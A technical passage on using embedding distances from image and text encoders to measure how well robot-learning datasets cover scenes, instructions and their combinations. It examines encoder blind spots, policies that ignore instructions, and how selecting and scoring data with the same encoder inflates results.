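Suppose an encoder and a policy each miss 10% of visual changes. If their misses are independent, 1% of changes are missed by both, so the encoder detects 90% of the changes the policy misses. Now suppose that neither ever misses the easiest 80% of changes, but each independently has a 50% chance of missing any of the other 20%. Each still misses 10% overall, but 5% of changes are missed by both, so the encoder detects only half of the changes the policy misses, even though neither model was copied from the other.

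Shared difficulty also biases a simple estimate of how many changes two encoders both miss. Suppose that, in a test, CLIP and DINO both detect 100 changes, CLIP alone detects another 40, and DINO alone detects another 20. If their misses were independent, both would miss about $40 \times 20 / 100 = 8$ changes. If their misses have a positive covariance, the true number is higher, but a developer can't work out how much higher from these counts. To do that, the developer needs a list of changes from a source other than the encoders.

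The covariance could be zero or negative for an encoder that learned from something quite different, such as depth measurements or robot movements. Choosing an encoder for its different training data would make more sense than choosing one because another company trained it. SigLIP and CLIP come from different companies, but both learned from captioned web images. DINO learned without captions, which removes one shared source of difficulty, but it also learned from ordinary photographs. An object that takes up few pixels may be hard for all three.

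### From image questions to robots

No study described here has taken scenes that require different robot actions and counted how many of them both the policy and a separate encoder fail to distinguish. The robot studies measure success rates after freezing, retraining or replacing an encoder, and all the comparisons of image encoders were done in simulation. The evidence about particular differences, such as orientation and quantity, comes almost entirely from questions about photographs.

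Robots may well do better than those results suggest. A question-answering model has to connect a visual detail with a word, and the gloved hand example shows that this step can fail by itself. A policy can move left without making that connection. If its demonstrations show some handles on the left and others on the right, training pushes it to use the difference. The diagram experiment suggests that later layers can learn to do this even when the image encoder stays frozen, as long as the encoder's output captures the difference.

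That reassurance applies only to differences the demonstrations contain. If every handle in them points the same way, OpenVLA's results with arrows and signs suggest that the policy may stop distinguishing handle directions. The off-the-shelf encoder may still distinguish them, but CLIP has a poor record on orientation, so it's a doubtful choice for checking. Coverage measurements are meant to find this kind of gap, but the policy's own encoder and CLIP could both miss it, so a developer shouldn't treat their agreement as two independent pieces of evidence that the handles are covered.

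## Whether text encoders notice the words that change the task

Developers can measure instruction coverage with the same formula as image coverage by running the dataset's instructions and a list of reference instructions through a text encoder. They can use CLIP's text encoder, as Xing and colleagues did for their diversity score, or a sentence encoder, a network that turns a whole sentence into one vector and usually learns from text alone.

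*Limited Linguistic Diversity in Embodied AI Datasets* (2026) reports that fewer than 2% of the instructions in VLA datasets have unique wording. The 20 nearest neighbours of an instruction may therefore all be the same sentence, so a developer should remove duplicates before counting. The paper also compared instructions by shared words, meaning and grammatical structure. On all three measures, a collection of natural conversations between people and robots was much more varied than any VLA dataset. Customers will therefore probably use many wordings that the demonstrations lack.

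### How a text distance can mislead

A text encoder can place two wordings of the same task far apart, which leads to a false alarm. It can also place two different tasks close together, which leads to false reassurance. A very simple encoder makes both errors at once. It gives every word its own vector, with all the vectors at right angles and of length 1, and adds up the vectors of the words in the sentence. If word $w$ occurs $n_w$ times in one instruction and $m_w$ times in the other, the cosine distance between them is

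$$d = 1 - \frac{\sum_w n_w m_w}{\sqrt{\sum_w n_w^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_w m_w^2}}$$

| Dataset instruction | New instruction | Same task? | Distance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Put the cup left of the plate | Place the mug to the left of the dish | Yes | 0.31 |
| Put the cup left of the plate | Put the plate left of the cup | No | 0 |
| Open the drawer | Pull the drawer out | Yes | 0.42 |
| Open the drawer | Do not open the drawer | No | 0.23 |

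Any radius large enough to include "pull the drawer out" also includes the order not to open it. The problem gets worse with longer instructions, because two extra words produce a smaller distance. Adding "do not" to an instruction of twelve different words produces a distance of only 0.07, which is within a radius of 0.10.

CLIP and SigLIP process words in order, so they can do better than this. But their training rarely requires them to, because the wrong captions in a batch seldom contain the same words as the right one in a different order.

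### Word order and relations

Researchers have tested this with photographs and captions, without robots. One early test was ARO, published by Yuksekgonul and colleagues in 2023. *Cross-Modal Masked Compositional Concept Modeling for Enhancing Visio-Linguistic Compositionality* (2026) describes its design. One part has 23,937 samples covering 48 relations, in which a model has to tell "a dog behind a tree" from "a tree behind a dog". Another has 28,748 samples that test whether a model attaches each property to the right object, as in "a crouching cat and an open door". In a third part, the model has to pick the correct caption from among scrambled versions of it.

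*Advancing Compositional Awareness in CLIP with Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2025) describes Winoground, another early test of this problem, in which each example has two images and two captions that differ only in word order. Under the strictest scoring, a model gets credit only if it chooses the right caption for each image and the right image for each caption. The two correct pairings must therefore have the two highest of the four similarity scores. Random scores meet this condition in 4 of the 24 possible orders, or 16.7% of the time.

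*CompoSET* (2026) gives recent scores for Winoground and several other tests. What's Up tests spatial relations such as "left of" and "under". SugarCrepe pairs an image with a true caption and a false one made by adding, swapping or replacing a word.

| Encoder | Winoground | What's Up | SugarCrepe |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CLIP, base | 7.5% | 2.2% | 78.6% |
| SigLIP 2, base | 10.8% | 2.1% | 84.1% |
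| SigLIP 2, large | 14.0% | 2.3% | 83.3% |
| SigLIP 2, SO400M | 15.2% | 4.2% | 84.3% |
| Guessing | 16.7% | 16.7% | 50.0% |

SigLIP 2 scores higher than CLIP on Winoground, but no better than guessing. On What's Up, every encoder scores far below guessing, which is a sign of collisions, as with the CLIP-blind pairs. The much higher SugarCrepe scores suggest that these encoders respond well to which words a caption contains, but much less to how they are arranged.

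A model can also fail these tests because its image encoder gives the two pictures nearly the same vector. Comparing the model's scores for choosing captions and choosing images can help show which encoder is at fault. On one part of the BISCOR test, *Adding simple structure at inference improves Vision-Language Compositionality* (2025) found that SigLIP 2 chose both captions correctly in 72.8% of cases but both images in only 24.6%. This suggests that the embeddings of the two captions differ little compared with those of the two images.

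The same paper shows that the encoder has some of the missing information. When captions differed only in which object had which colour, SigLIP 2 scored 2.8% under the strict rule. The score rose to as much as 95.4% when it compared segments of the caption with parts of the image. The same method didn't help with sizes, where the score stayed below 10%. So SigLIP 2 recognises the colours, but a single vector for the whole caption or image doesn't reliably record which object each colour belongs to. Instruction coverage normally uses one vector per instruction, so it has the same weakness.

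The text-only part of SugarCrepe++ comes closest to what a coverage tool does. *No Hard Negatives Required* (2026) describes a test with two captions that share a meaning and a third that differs. The encoder passes if it ranks the matching captions above the false one. A developer could use the same design to check whether an encoder places a robot instruction closer to its paraphrase than to an instruction for the opposite task. Sentence encoders would need this test too, since scores on photographs and captions don't show how well they perform.

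A text encoder and a policy may miss different distinctions between instructions. π0, for example, uses SigLIP's image encoder but processes instructions with a language model, so CLIP's text encoder may merge two instructions that π0 can distinguish. If the demonstrations contained only one of the two, the coverage measurement would still be misleading, because it wouldn't show that the other was missing.

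### Negation

*Vision-Language Models Do Not Understand Negation* (Alhamoud, Alshammari and colleagues, 2025) tested CLIP-type and other models on 79,000 examples in 18 variations, covering photographs, videos and medical images. The two tasks were to find images that contain some objects but not others, and to choose among captions, some of which contained negation. The models often did no better than guessing.

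One likely reason is that the captions used in pretraining rarely contain negations. *Not Just What's There* (2026) cites a finding that at most 0.7% do. Alhamoud and colleagues tried to make up for this by retraining CLIP on millions of synthetic captions with negations. *Not Just What's There* warns that such retraining can make the encoder worse at what it already does well, and adds a separate module for negation instead.

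*How and where does CLIP process negation?* (Quantmeyer, 2024) located parts of CLIP's text encoder that process the word "not", so the encoder doesn't simply discard it. As with real and look-alike objects, a trained classifier might therefore detect a negation that barely affects the cosine distance.

Negation is also a problem in robot demonstrations. A recording of someone opening a drawer has an obvious instruction, but people rarely record someone leaving a drawer closed. Prohibitions usually appear inside a longer request, such as "clear the table but don't touch the knife". If the text encoder places this request close to "clear the table", the prohibition will look covered even though no demonstration contains one.

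### Reading a plot of instruction embeddings

*Grounding Hierarchical Vision-Language-Action Models Through Explicit Language-Action Alignment* (Wulff, Tavella and colleagues, 2026) plots CLIP and SigLIP 2 embeddings of images and instructions from Language Table, a dataset in which a robot arm pushes coloured blocks. In the CLIP plot, the images form well-separated groups, while the instructions mostly form one cluster with some internal structure, plus one separate group. Images and instructions lie largely apart with both encoders.

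The plots don't establish whether CLIP can tell the instructions apart, because t-SNE distorts larger distances. Two opposite instructions could lie in the same cluster and still be further apart in the original space than a sensible radius. Nearly all the instructions are also about pushing blocks, so even a good encoder might put them in one cluster. A developer who wants to know whether "left" and "right" instructions fall within that radius of each other has to measure the distance in the original space.

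### When unusual wording is a real gap

When an encoder places a paraphrase far from the training instructions, the policy may in fact handle that paraphrase worse. *MolmoSpaces* (Kim, Pumacay and colleagues, 2026) tested policies in simulated homes on picking up an object, and varied the instruction's verb phrase by how often it occurs in DROID, which is part of these policies' training data. π0's success rate was within 1% of the newer π0.5's with common phrasing, but 14% below it with less common phrasing.

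So a rare phrasing was a larger gap in coverage for π0 than for π0.5, a difference that a fixed text encoder can't show. Kim and colleagues conclude that π0's weakness lies in how it processes language, because it could make the movement when the wording was familiar. They assume that both policies had similar DROID data, and leave open whether the result holds for other tasks. The simulation's success rates for picking up objects correlated at 0.96 with results from 752 real-robot trials, which supports its use.

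The study counted phrases, which requires no encoder. A developer can do the same for any dataset with written instructions and then test the policy on the rare phrases.

Kim and colleagues also blocked one camera at a time. π0.5 succeeded in 2% of trials without the wrist camera and 20% without the external camera. An average that weights both cameras and the instruction equally would therefore misrepresent how much this policy relies on each.

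### Policies that ignore the instruction

Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, found that rewording the instructions lowered the success of ten policies by an average of 25.3 percentage points. That is a large loss, although they call it minor because most of the other six kinds of disturbance they tested, all visual or physical, lowered success more. The loss ranged from 14 points for a version of OpenVLA-OFT, a faster successor to OpenVLA, to almost 50 for OpenVLA itself.

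A policy may cope with rewording because it understands the new words or because it ignores the instruction. To find out which, Fei and colleagues removed the instruction, and OpenVLA-OFT's success on one group of tasks hardly changed. When they named a different object in the same scene, such as tomato sauce instead of alphabet soup, success dropped to nearly zero, and the robot tended to carry out the original task.

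This makes high scores on reworded instructions hard to interpret. *RoboSeed* (2026) reports that a newer policy succeeded on 83.86% of LIBERO-Plus's language variants, but cautions that the comparison doesn't show the policy understands all variations in language.

*When Vision Overrides Language* (Fang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measured the problem in more detail by giving policies new instructions that were feasible in the simulated scenes they had trained on. The table also shows the policies' success rates on the ordinary tasks with the instruction removed. Their normal rates on those tasks, with the instruction included, were between 94% and 97%.

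| Policy | Ordinary tasks, no instruction | New instruction: touched the named object | New instruction: completed it | New instruction: completed the trained task instead |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 69.1% | 4.7% | 0.4% | 78.6% |
| π0 | 18.5% | 28.8% | 9.6% | 45.0% |
| π0.5 | 51.7% | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |

Lack of skill can't explain the last column, since a robot that understood the instruction but couldn't do the new task would at least have reached for the named object. When Fang and colleagues removed the trained task's object and kept the instructions the same, the average success rate rose from 20% to 40%. The familiar object had evidently been drawing the policies away from the named one.

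Removing the instruction is a less clear test, because an empty instruction is unlike anything in training. π0's fall to 18.5% could mean that it uses the words or that the empty input disrupts it. *LangForce* (2026) avoids this problem by training a policy without instructions. Across 24 simulated tasks, that policy succeeded in 44.6% of trials, compared with 47.8% for the version trained with instructions. The scenes alone were enough to identify most of the tasks that the policy could do.

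A text encoder can distinguish instructions that the policy treats as the same. Suppose the demonstrations include "pick up the soup" in one scene and "pick up the sauce" in another. CLIP can tell the two instructions apart and correctly finds both in the dataset, so instruction coverage is 100%. If the policy ignores words, that figure doesn't predict what the robot will do when a customer asks for the sauce in the soup scene. Collecting more wordings would raise or maintain coverage without improving the robot's behaviour.

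The policy's own encoder might not expose the problem either, because its late layers may give a request for sauce in the soup scene almost the same embedding as the training example for soup.

### How often the robot does the wrong task well

A plain success rate mixes failures to follow the instruction with failures of movement. Wilcox, Chang and colleagues (2026), in *MESA*, separate them by checking whether a robot that failed its assigned task completed another feasible one. If $S$ is the rate of success on the assigned task and $D$ the rate of completing a different one, the language-following rate is

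$$L = \frac{S}{S + D}$$

Every demonstration and test uses a different scene, and each scene allows several tasks, so the image alone doesn't determine which task the robot should do.

With familiar tasks and a single arm, π0.5 had a success rate of 62.8% and a language-following rate of 87.6%. These figures imply that it completed the wrong task in about 9% of trials and no task in the remaining 28%. When the instruction named a kind of object absent from the training data, success fell to 26.4% and language following to 44.1%, implying that the robot completed the wrong task in about 33% of trials, more often than the right one.

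The language-following rate $L$ excludes trials in which the robot completed nothing. If a robot reaches for the wrong cup and drops it, that trial doesn't lower $L$, so $L$ can be high even when the robot misunderstands many instructions.

The poor result on new objects doesn't mean the instructions were unclear. On MESA's two-armed version of this test, π0.5 had a language-following rate of 28.7%, while an agent built on the general model GPT-6.1-Sol reached 79.5% without training on the demonstrations. The agent was tested on only 10 trials per task instead of 50, but the smaller sample can't explain so large a gap.

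π0.5 followed instructions much better on MESA's familiar tasks than in Fang and colleagues' experiment. The benchmarks differ in several ways, but the training data offer a plausible explanation. In LIBERO, which supplied Fang and colleagues' scenes, a scene often appears with only a few of the tasks it allows, so the policy can learn to recognise the scene and ignore the words. MESA's demonstrations make that shortcut much less useful.

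### Combinations that separate measurements miss

Measuring images and instructions separately can hide this difference in the training data. Suppose a cup and a bowl stand on a table, which is wooden in one kitchen and white in another. The robot may receive either of two instructions, and the dataset contains these demonstrations:

| | "Pick up the cup" | "Pick up the bowl" |
| --- | --- | --- |
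| Wooden table | 50 | 50 |
| White table | 50 | 0 |

Both tables and both instructions appear in the data, so image coverage and instruction coverage are each 100%, even with perfect encoders. But no demonstration shows the robot picking up the bowl from the white table. A policy could learn to pick up the cup whenever the table is white and still get every training example right.

The gap can grow quickly. With 100 scenes and 100 instructions, 100 demonstrations are enough to include every scene and every instruction once, yet they contain only 1% of the 10,000 combinations. Some combinations will be impossible, such as opening a drawer in a scene without one. Let $F$ be the set of feasible combinations of a reference image $q$ and an instruction $l$. A developer can then require each one to have enough demonstrations that match both parts:

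$$\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{pair}} = \frac{\bigl|\{(q,l) \in F : \text{at least } k \text{ demonstrations lie within } r_{\text{image}} \text{ of } q \text{ and } r_{\text{text}} \text{ of } l\}\bigr|}{|F|}$$

In the example, this gives 75%. Simply joining the image and text vectors may hide the missing combination. Suppose the text distance between the two instructions is 0.12, and the developer scales both vectors to equal length before joining them. The joint distance from "white table, bowl" to "white table, cup" is then the average of the image distance, 0, and the text distance, 0.12, which is 0.06. At a radius of 0.10, the missing combination counts as covered. A separate limit of 0.10 on the text distance would have exposed it.

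Policies can also take the opposite shortcut and respond to a word regardless of the scene. *Unmasking the Illusion of Embodied Reasoning in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) recombined layouts and instructions while keeping the required movements familiar. GR00T-N1.6 aimed correctly in 100% of trials with "top" or "bottom" but in 5% with "red" or "blue", where guessing would give 50%. The word "red" triggered a learned downward movement, wherever the red object was. An instruction can therefore strongly affect a policy and still lead to the wrong action.

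A missing combination doesn't always cause a failure. In MESA's tests with new combinations of familiar subtasks, π0.5's language-following rate was 81.5%, only 6 points below its rate on the training tasks, although its success rate fell from 62.8% to 46.7%. π0.5's training data contained many other combinations from which it could learn what the words meant. If each scene in the training data comes with only one instruction, the policy has no such examples, so a developer has more reason to add the missing combinations or test them individually.

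## What happens when one encoder both selects the data and scores it

A developer who finds gaps with DINO will be tempted to fill them with DINO too. Suppose 20 of 100 reference images have no training image within the radius, so coverage is 80%. For each of these 20 images, the developer finds an unused recording within the radius and adds it to the dataset. At $k = 1$, coverage is now 100%. This result was guaranteed because the developer chose the recordings by the same condition that the formula counts.

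The robot itself may not improve. Suppose the uncovered images all show a blue mug with its handle turned away, and the encoder responds to the colour but not to the handle. The pool contains 1,000 recordings of blue mugs, of which 10 have the handle turned away. All 1,000 fill the gap equally well by the encoder's distances, so 20 picks will include, on average, 0.2 recordings with a turned handle. The policy then trains on almost no turned handles, so it may acquire the encoder's blind spot even if the two had nothing in common beforehand.

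The clearest measurements of this effect come from image generation, where no robot is involved.

### A better score without better pictures

Researchers usually rank image generators by Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones. They run about 50,000 of each through Inception-v3, an image classifier, and take the 2,048 numbers from its second-to-last layer. They then summarise each set by its mean $\mu$ and covariance $\Sigma$:

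$$\mathrm{FID} = \|\mu_r - \mu_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\left(\Sigma_r + \Sigma_g - 2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\right)$$

where $r$ stands for real and $g$ for generated. With a single feature, this is the squared difference between the two means plus the squared difference between the two standard deviations. Lower is better.

Inception-v3 learned to sort photographs into the 1,000 classes of ImageNet, none of which is a person or a face. *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* (Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues, 2022) mapped which parts of a generated portrait affect FID most. These were mostly outside the face, where the classifier had detected a seat belt or a bow tie.

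They then tested how far selection alone could lower the score. They generated 250,000 portraits with an existing generator, StyleGAN2, and gave each portrait a weight. They adjusted the weights to minimise FID and used them as probabilities to draw 50,000 portraits. The generator didn't change. The table shows the Fréchet distance for random and selected portraits, calculated with four encoders.

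| Encoder used for scoring | Random portraits | Selected portraits | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Inception-v3, also used for selection | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66.4% |
| ResNet-50, another ImageNet classifier | 6.11 | 3.85 | −37.0% |
| SwAV, trained without class labels | 1.42 | 1.24 | −12.7% |
| CLIP | 2.76 | 2.64 | −4.3% |

Kynkäänniemi and colleagues note that a 60% drop in FID would normally count as a major breakthrough, obvious to anyone who looked at the pictures. But the portraits with the largest and smallest weights had visible flaws in roughly equal proportions. The CLIP-based distance changed little here, but it fell by about 40% in another comparison where the pictures did look better, which suggests that the small change was not just due to CLIP distances responding weakly to quality.

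More than half of the false improvement also appeared when coverage was scored with ResNet-50, which wasn't used to select the data but was trained on the same classes. A second encoder is therefore a poor check if its training was similar to the first one's.

The loop can also arise by accident. A generator called Projected FastGAN is trained using a network pretrained on ImageNet. At about the same FID as StyleGAN2, it produced more distorted faces, and the CLIP-based distance correctly ranked it lower. Its developers hadn't selected any images to lower FID, but Kynkäänniemi and colleagues believe that information about ImageNet classes leaked in through the pretrained network. They still consider FID dependable for following a single training run. It is less dependable for comparing two systems when only one has had this help.

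### Changing the encoder changes the ranking

*Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* (Stein, Cresswell and colleagues, 2023) compared FID with human judgement on a larger scale. More than 1,000 paid participants looked at images from 41 generators, one at a time, and decided whether each was real. A generator did well if people often mistook its images for real ones. Outside the simple CIFAR-10 collection, no common metric calculated with Inception-v3 correlated strongly with these results. FID often ranked generative adversarial networks (GANs) above diffusion models whose images people found more realistic. When Stein and colleagues replaced Inception-v3 with DINOv2, the Fréchet distance agreed much better with human judgement, so they recommended DINOv2 for all such metrics.

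DINOv2 worked well for evaluating generators that had not been trained to improve their DINOv2 scores. *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (Yang, Geng and colleagues, 2026) shows how to train generators directly on the Fréchet distance, using any encoder. Its table of results comes close to a controlled experiment on self-scoring. Each row below shows the same small generator after further training against the encoder named on the left. Each score is a ratio, scaled so that held-out real photographs get 1.00.

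| Trained against | Inception-v3 | DINOv2 | SigLIP 2 | CLIP |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 1.98 | 10.13 | 31.03 | 23.30 |
| Inception-v3 | 0.48 | 7.52 | 26.02 | 21.07 |
| DINOv2 | 2.91 | 2.11 | 16.92 | 15.83 |
| SigLIP 2 | 4.60 | 4.27 | 3.61 | 10.84 |

Training against SigLIP 2 cut the SigLIP 2 score to less than an eighth of its original value and the CLIP score to slightly less than half. The training did improve the images, but the score from the encoder it optimised for greatly exaggerates the gain. That score can even reach absurd values, such as 0.48, which means that the generated images are closer to the training photographs than other real photographs are. In a preference study, people chose real photographs more often than images from the best generator tested, although the generator had the better FID (0.77 against 1.68).

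With enough training, the scores can move in opposite directions. In *AdvFD*, Gao, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained another generator against Inception-v3. Between 50,000 and 75,000 steps, its Inception score improved by 29.4% while its CLIP score worsened by 8.5%. They also found a fixed noise pattern that lowers FID from 3.31 to 2.56, even though it is plainly visible in the pictures.

DINOv2 has the same weakness. *Representation Distribution Matching for One-Step Visual Generation* (Feng, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained a generator against DINOv2 alone, and the DINOv2 distance fell to 1.01 on a scale where real photographs score 1.00. Some of the generated lizards were hard to tell from photographs, but the typewriters still had implausible keys.

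Yang and colleagues now average the score over several encoders, as do Feng and colleagues. Averaging makes the score harder to game, but the measurement is still circular if some of those encoders were also used in training. Feng and colleagues trained against ten of their fourteen encoders and held out the other four. The average score over all fourteen fell from 2.05 to 1.30, closing 71% of the gap to real photographs. Over the four held-out encoders, it fell from 1.98 to 1.54, closing only 45% of the gap.

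The evaluation also used PickScore, a model trained to predict which images people like. It scored the new generator's images above those from its starting point in 71.2% of pairs. But it also scored the generated images above real photographs in 63.6% of comparisons, so it evidently measures something other than realism.

### What CLIP filtering leaves out

In these experiments, the selected images were used only for scoring. If a developer instead trains a model on the selected data, that data can lack whatever the selecting encoder handles badly.

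*DataComp* is a project for building image-text datasets from a huge pool of web data. A standard step is CLIP filtering, which keeps an image and its caption only if CLIP gives them similar embeddings. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024) found that this step was more likely to exclude material relating to LGBTQ+ identity and non-Western regions, and that it removed a larger share of data from groups that were already under-represented than from over-represented ones.

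In an invented example, kitchens from one region make up 10% of a pool. If the filter keeps 20% of them and 40% of all other images, their share of the filtered data is

$$\frac{0.10 \times 0.20}{0.10 \times 0.20 + 0.90 \times 0.40} \approx 5.3\%$$

The filter has halved the share of the data that comes from the kitchens that needed more coverage. If the developer also draws the reference images from the filtered data, those kitchens will be just as rare among the images used to compute the coverage score.

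The paper points out that the filter's supporters justified it by results such as accuracy on ImageNet. ImageNet accuracy does test the trained model, but it reveals little about regions or groups that ImageNet hardly contains. A robot developer who used CLIP to discard recordings that match their instructions poorly would run a similar risk. CLIP was less accurate on the photographs that Massiceti and colleagues tested, so such a filter might discard many of the recordings made in difficult light.

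### Choosing robot demonstrations by embedding similarity

*Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves* (Zha, Badithela et al., 2025) uses a policy's embedding to decide which demonstrations to collect, but evaluates the result by whether the robot completes its task. The method starts with a dataset in which each demonstration varies one factor, such as lighting, camera position or table height, and chooses which factors to vary in the next $K$ demonstrations.

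In the standard version of the method, they remove the demonstrations for a pair of factors, add them back in steps, train a new policy at each step and measure its success rate. They then fit a curve to the results:

$$\hat{\Phi}(n) = 1 - a\,(n + m)^{b}, \qquad a > 0,\ b < 0$$

where $n$ is the number of demonstrations for this pair and $m$ the number for everything else. Extending the curve by $K$ demonstrations gives the expected improvement, and the pair with the largest improvement gets the whole budget. Four points per curve are often enough, but each point requires a trained policy and, on hardware, a dozen or more trials.

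The cheaper version, FSC-Proxy, replaces those trials with photographs of the starting scenes in the target environments. For each photograph $q$, it finds the most similar training image according to the policy $\pi$, then averages over all the photographs:

$$\bar{c}_\pi = \frac{1}{|Q|} \sum_{q \in Q} \max_{x \in D} \cos\bigl(\varphi_\pi(q), \varphi_\pi(x)\bigr)$$

The metric first rescales the similarities to lie between 0 and 1, then averages them. It is close to embedding coverage with $k = 1$, which instead counts how many similarities pass a threshold. Each point on the curve comes from a differently trained policy, so both the encoder and the data change from point to point.

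The table shows success rates in simulation after Zha and colleagues collected the recommended demonstrations and retrained the policy. They ran thousands of trials per policy.

| New demonstrations, task | Equal split | All on the weakest factor | FSC-Proxy | Standard version |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20, pick and place | 56.1% | 58.7% | 70.9% | 62.0% |
| 20, peg insertion | 43.8% | 42.0% | 45.2% | 45.5% |
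| 20, pulling a cube with a tool | 57.7% | 73.3% | 73.5% | 76.3% |
| 100, pick and place | 64.3% | 65.9% | 74.1% | 64.4% |
| 100, peg insertion | 49.5% | 52.7% | 53.3% | 57.9% |
| 100, pulling a cube with a tool | 78.5% | 62.5% | 73.4% | 83.4% |

With 20 new demonstrations, embedding similarity beat an equal split by an average of about 11 points. With 100, the advantage shrank to about 3 points, and the equal split did better on the cube task, although the paper describes FSC-Proxy as consistently better than the baselines. The paper also calls the method insensitive to the number of neighbours, but with 20 new demonstrations for the cube task, changing $k$ from 1 to 5 lowered the success rate from 73.5% to 41.7%, well below the equal split. A developer would have needed success rates to know which $k$ to use.

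On a real arm, the standard version beat the alternatives by up to 26%, with 12 to 20 trials per policy. The hardware evidence for FSC-Proxy is encouraging but thin. In two of the three tasks with a fine-tuned π0, FSC-Proxy chose the same pair of factors as the standard version, but there were only two or three pairs to choose from, so random guessing would match at least two of the three choices a third of the time. The result also depended on the embedding. Similarity based on π0's attention weights identified the best pair in those two tasks, while similarity based on an early version of its action identified only the worst pair.

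### What an outside outcome settles

In the simulated pick-and-place task, the robot succeeds if a toy tomato ends up within 5 cm of the centre of a plate, which is measured without any embedding. If the policy's encoder had chosen useless demonstrations, the success rate would have shown it, but the average similarity might well have risen anyway. The comparison with an equal split is therefore informative even where FSC-Proxy does worse.

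The success rates show that embedding similarity can help to choose data, but not that any particular similarity is high enough for a scene to count as safely covered. They also apply only to the conditions in the trials, which vary the factors that Zha and colleagues had listed. If the policy fails on glass tabletops and no trial has one, the success rate won't reflect that. The average success rate can also rise while the policy gets worse in one rare condition.

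The choice of trials can make the evaluation circular again. If a developer skips trials in scenes that the selecting encoder places close to the training data, the developer will miss any failures there. Majumdar and colleagues collected demonstrations after RoboART's predictions, and Liao and colleagues retrained with VLAMotor. For the same reason, the gain from each needs testing on scenes that the embedding did not choose.

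Even physical trials are a less independent test when their results are used to decide what data to collect. The standard version of Zha and colleagues' method chooses factors based on success in the target environments, and is then evaluated in environments of the same kind. That is fair for a robot that will work in those environments, but it would probably do somewhat worse in conditions that weren't used to choose the factors.

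### Keeping an encoder and a set of trials out of selection

The developer should keep one encoder and one set of physical trials out of every decision about what data to collect or discard. The developer should choose both before selection begins, and fix the radius, the reference images and the trial conditions at the same time.

The reserved encoder needs to differ from the selecting one in more than name or size. *GPIC* (2026) found that versions of DINOv2 give different scores but broadly consistent evaluations of generators, so a larger DINOv2 would add little as a check on a smaller one. *Generate in Reconstruction Space, Match in Semantic Space* (2026) treats CLIP rather than DINOv2 as the strictly independent check, because some of its generators learned from DINOv3.

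Suppose a developer selects demonstrations with DINO, and DINO coverage rises from 70% to 95%. If CLIP coverage rises from 68% to 85%, the new data probably added some real variety, since a smaller gain is normal for an encoder that wasn't used to select the data. If CLIP coverage only reaches 69%, the developer should look at the new recordings before claiming that the gaps are closed. The reserved trials must include turned handles regardless of the coverage measured with either encoder.

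A reserved set of trials stays independent only while nobody acts on its results. If the robot fails on turned handles in those trials, the developer should collect more data with turned handles. The developer can then use the same trials to check whether the repair worked, but the next overall success rate has to come from new trials.

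## Independent checks on an embedding-based coverage claim

A failure in the reserved trials shows that the robot has a problem, but not whether the coverage measure had indicated any risk of failure. To find that out, a developer has to test the measure as well as the robot. Much of this testing needs only images and demonstration records, so a developer can reject a bad measure before running many robot trials.

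### Changing one physical factor

The developer photographs a scene, changes one thing, such as the direction of a mug's handle, and photographs it again. The developer also takes repeat photographs with nothing changed, because sensor noise and flickering light shift the embedding too. For a factor $f$, the comparison is

$$S_f = \frac{\text{median of } d(\varphi(x), \varphi(x_f))}{\text{95th percentile of } d(\varphi(x), \varphi(x'))}$$

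where $x_f$ is the scene after the change and $x'$ a repeat photograph. If $S_f$ is below 1, the noise typically hides the change. For an instruction, the developer can change one word, such as "left" to "right", and use harmless paraphrases in place of the repeat photographs.

The distances in this example are invented:

| Change | Distance | $S_f$ |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None (95th percentile of repeat photographs) | 0.03 | |
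| Handle turned | 0.02 | 0.7 |
| Table lowered by 5 cm | 0.06 | 2 |
| Blue lighting | 0.25 | 8.3 |

The lowered table counts as covered at a radius of 0.10 but would not at 0.05. The turned handle would count as covered at any useful radius, because any radius large enough to include repeat photographs also includes the turned handle.

Gao and colleagues used edits of this kind to get their distances for a fork, a spoon and a moved knife. A simulator makes the matching exact. *Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026) re-renders the same views with a different object shape, light position, colour or floor, while keeping the cameras and the objects' centres fixed. For robot scenes, Fei and colleagues' LIBERO-Plus already provides separate settings for the light's colour, direction, highlights and shadows, and for the camera's distance, position and orientation.

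A collection with many views of each object may still be unsuitable if more than the horizontal viewing angle changes between views. *Not all Views are Created Equal* (2024) uses one with 72 renderings per household object, five degrees apart, but the camera's elevation and the lighting also vary. A shift in the embedding between two neighbouring views could come from the angle, the elevation or the lighting.

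Orientation coverage particularly needs an independent check. In *PoseBench*, Yeasmin, Wyatt and Lian (2026) tested 31 encoders, including versions of CLIP, DINOv2 and DINOv3, on 125 objects. They rendered each object from 162 known orientations, then used each encoder to find the five renderings most similar to a new picture. Averaged across the encoders, about 8% of these matches were more than 90 degrees from the correct orientation when the new picture was also a rendering, and 44% were when it was a real photograph.

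Some of that increase comes from comparing photographs with renderings, which a developer comparing only real photographs would avoid. But Yeasmin and colleagues removed the background and compared small patches of the object. A coverage tool that uses one vector for a whole kitchen has neither advantage, so its errors could be worse.

An encoder's size did not reliably predict its quality. DINOv3-Small, with 21 million parameters, did as well on photographs as DINOv2-Giant, with 1.1 billion. Most encoders represented orientation best in a middle layer for renderings but in a later layer for photographs. A developer should therefore run the check at the layer the coverage tool uses, and with the robot's own camera.

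If changing factors one by one takes too long, the developer can vary several together and separate their effects by regression. *MAPS* (2026) did this for image classifiers. Camera distance had the largest effect on the margin between the right class and its closest competitor, while lighting had a smaller effect. Embedding distances could rank these factors differently than classification margins do.

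This check covers only the factors that somebody thought to change. It can also miss combinations, such as a handle that the encoder detects in daylight but not in dim light. A large $S_f$ shows that the encoder responds to a factor, but the robot may not need to respond to it.

### Deleting a condition from the dataset

A more direct check is to create a gap on purpose. The developer keeps the reference images fixed, deletes every demonstration of one condition and recalculates coverage.

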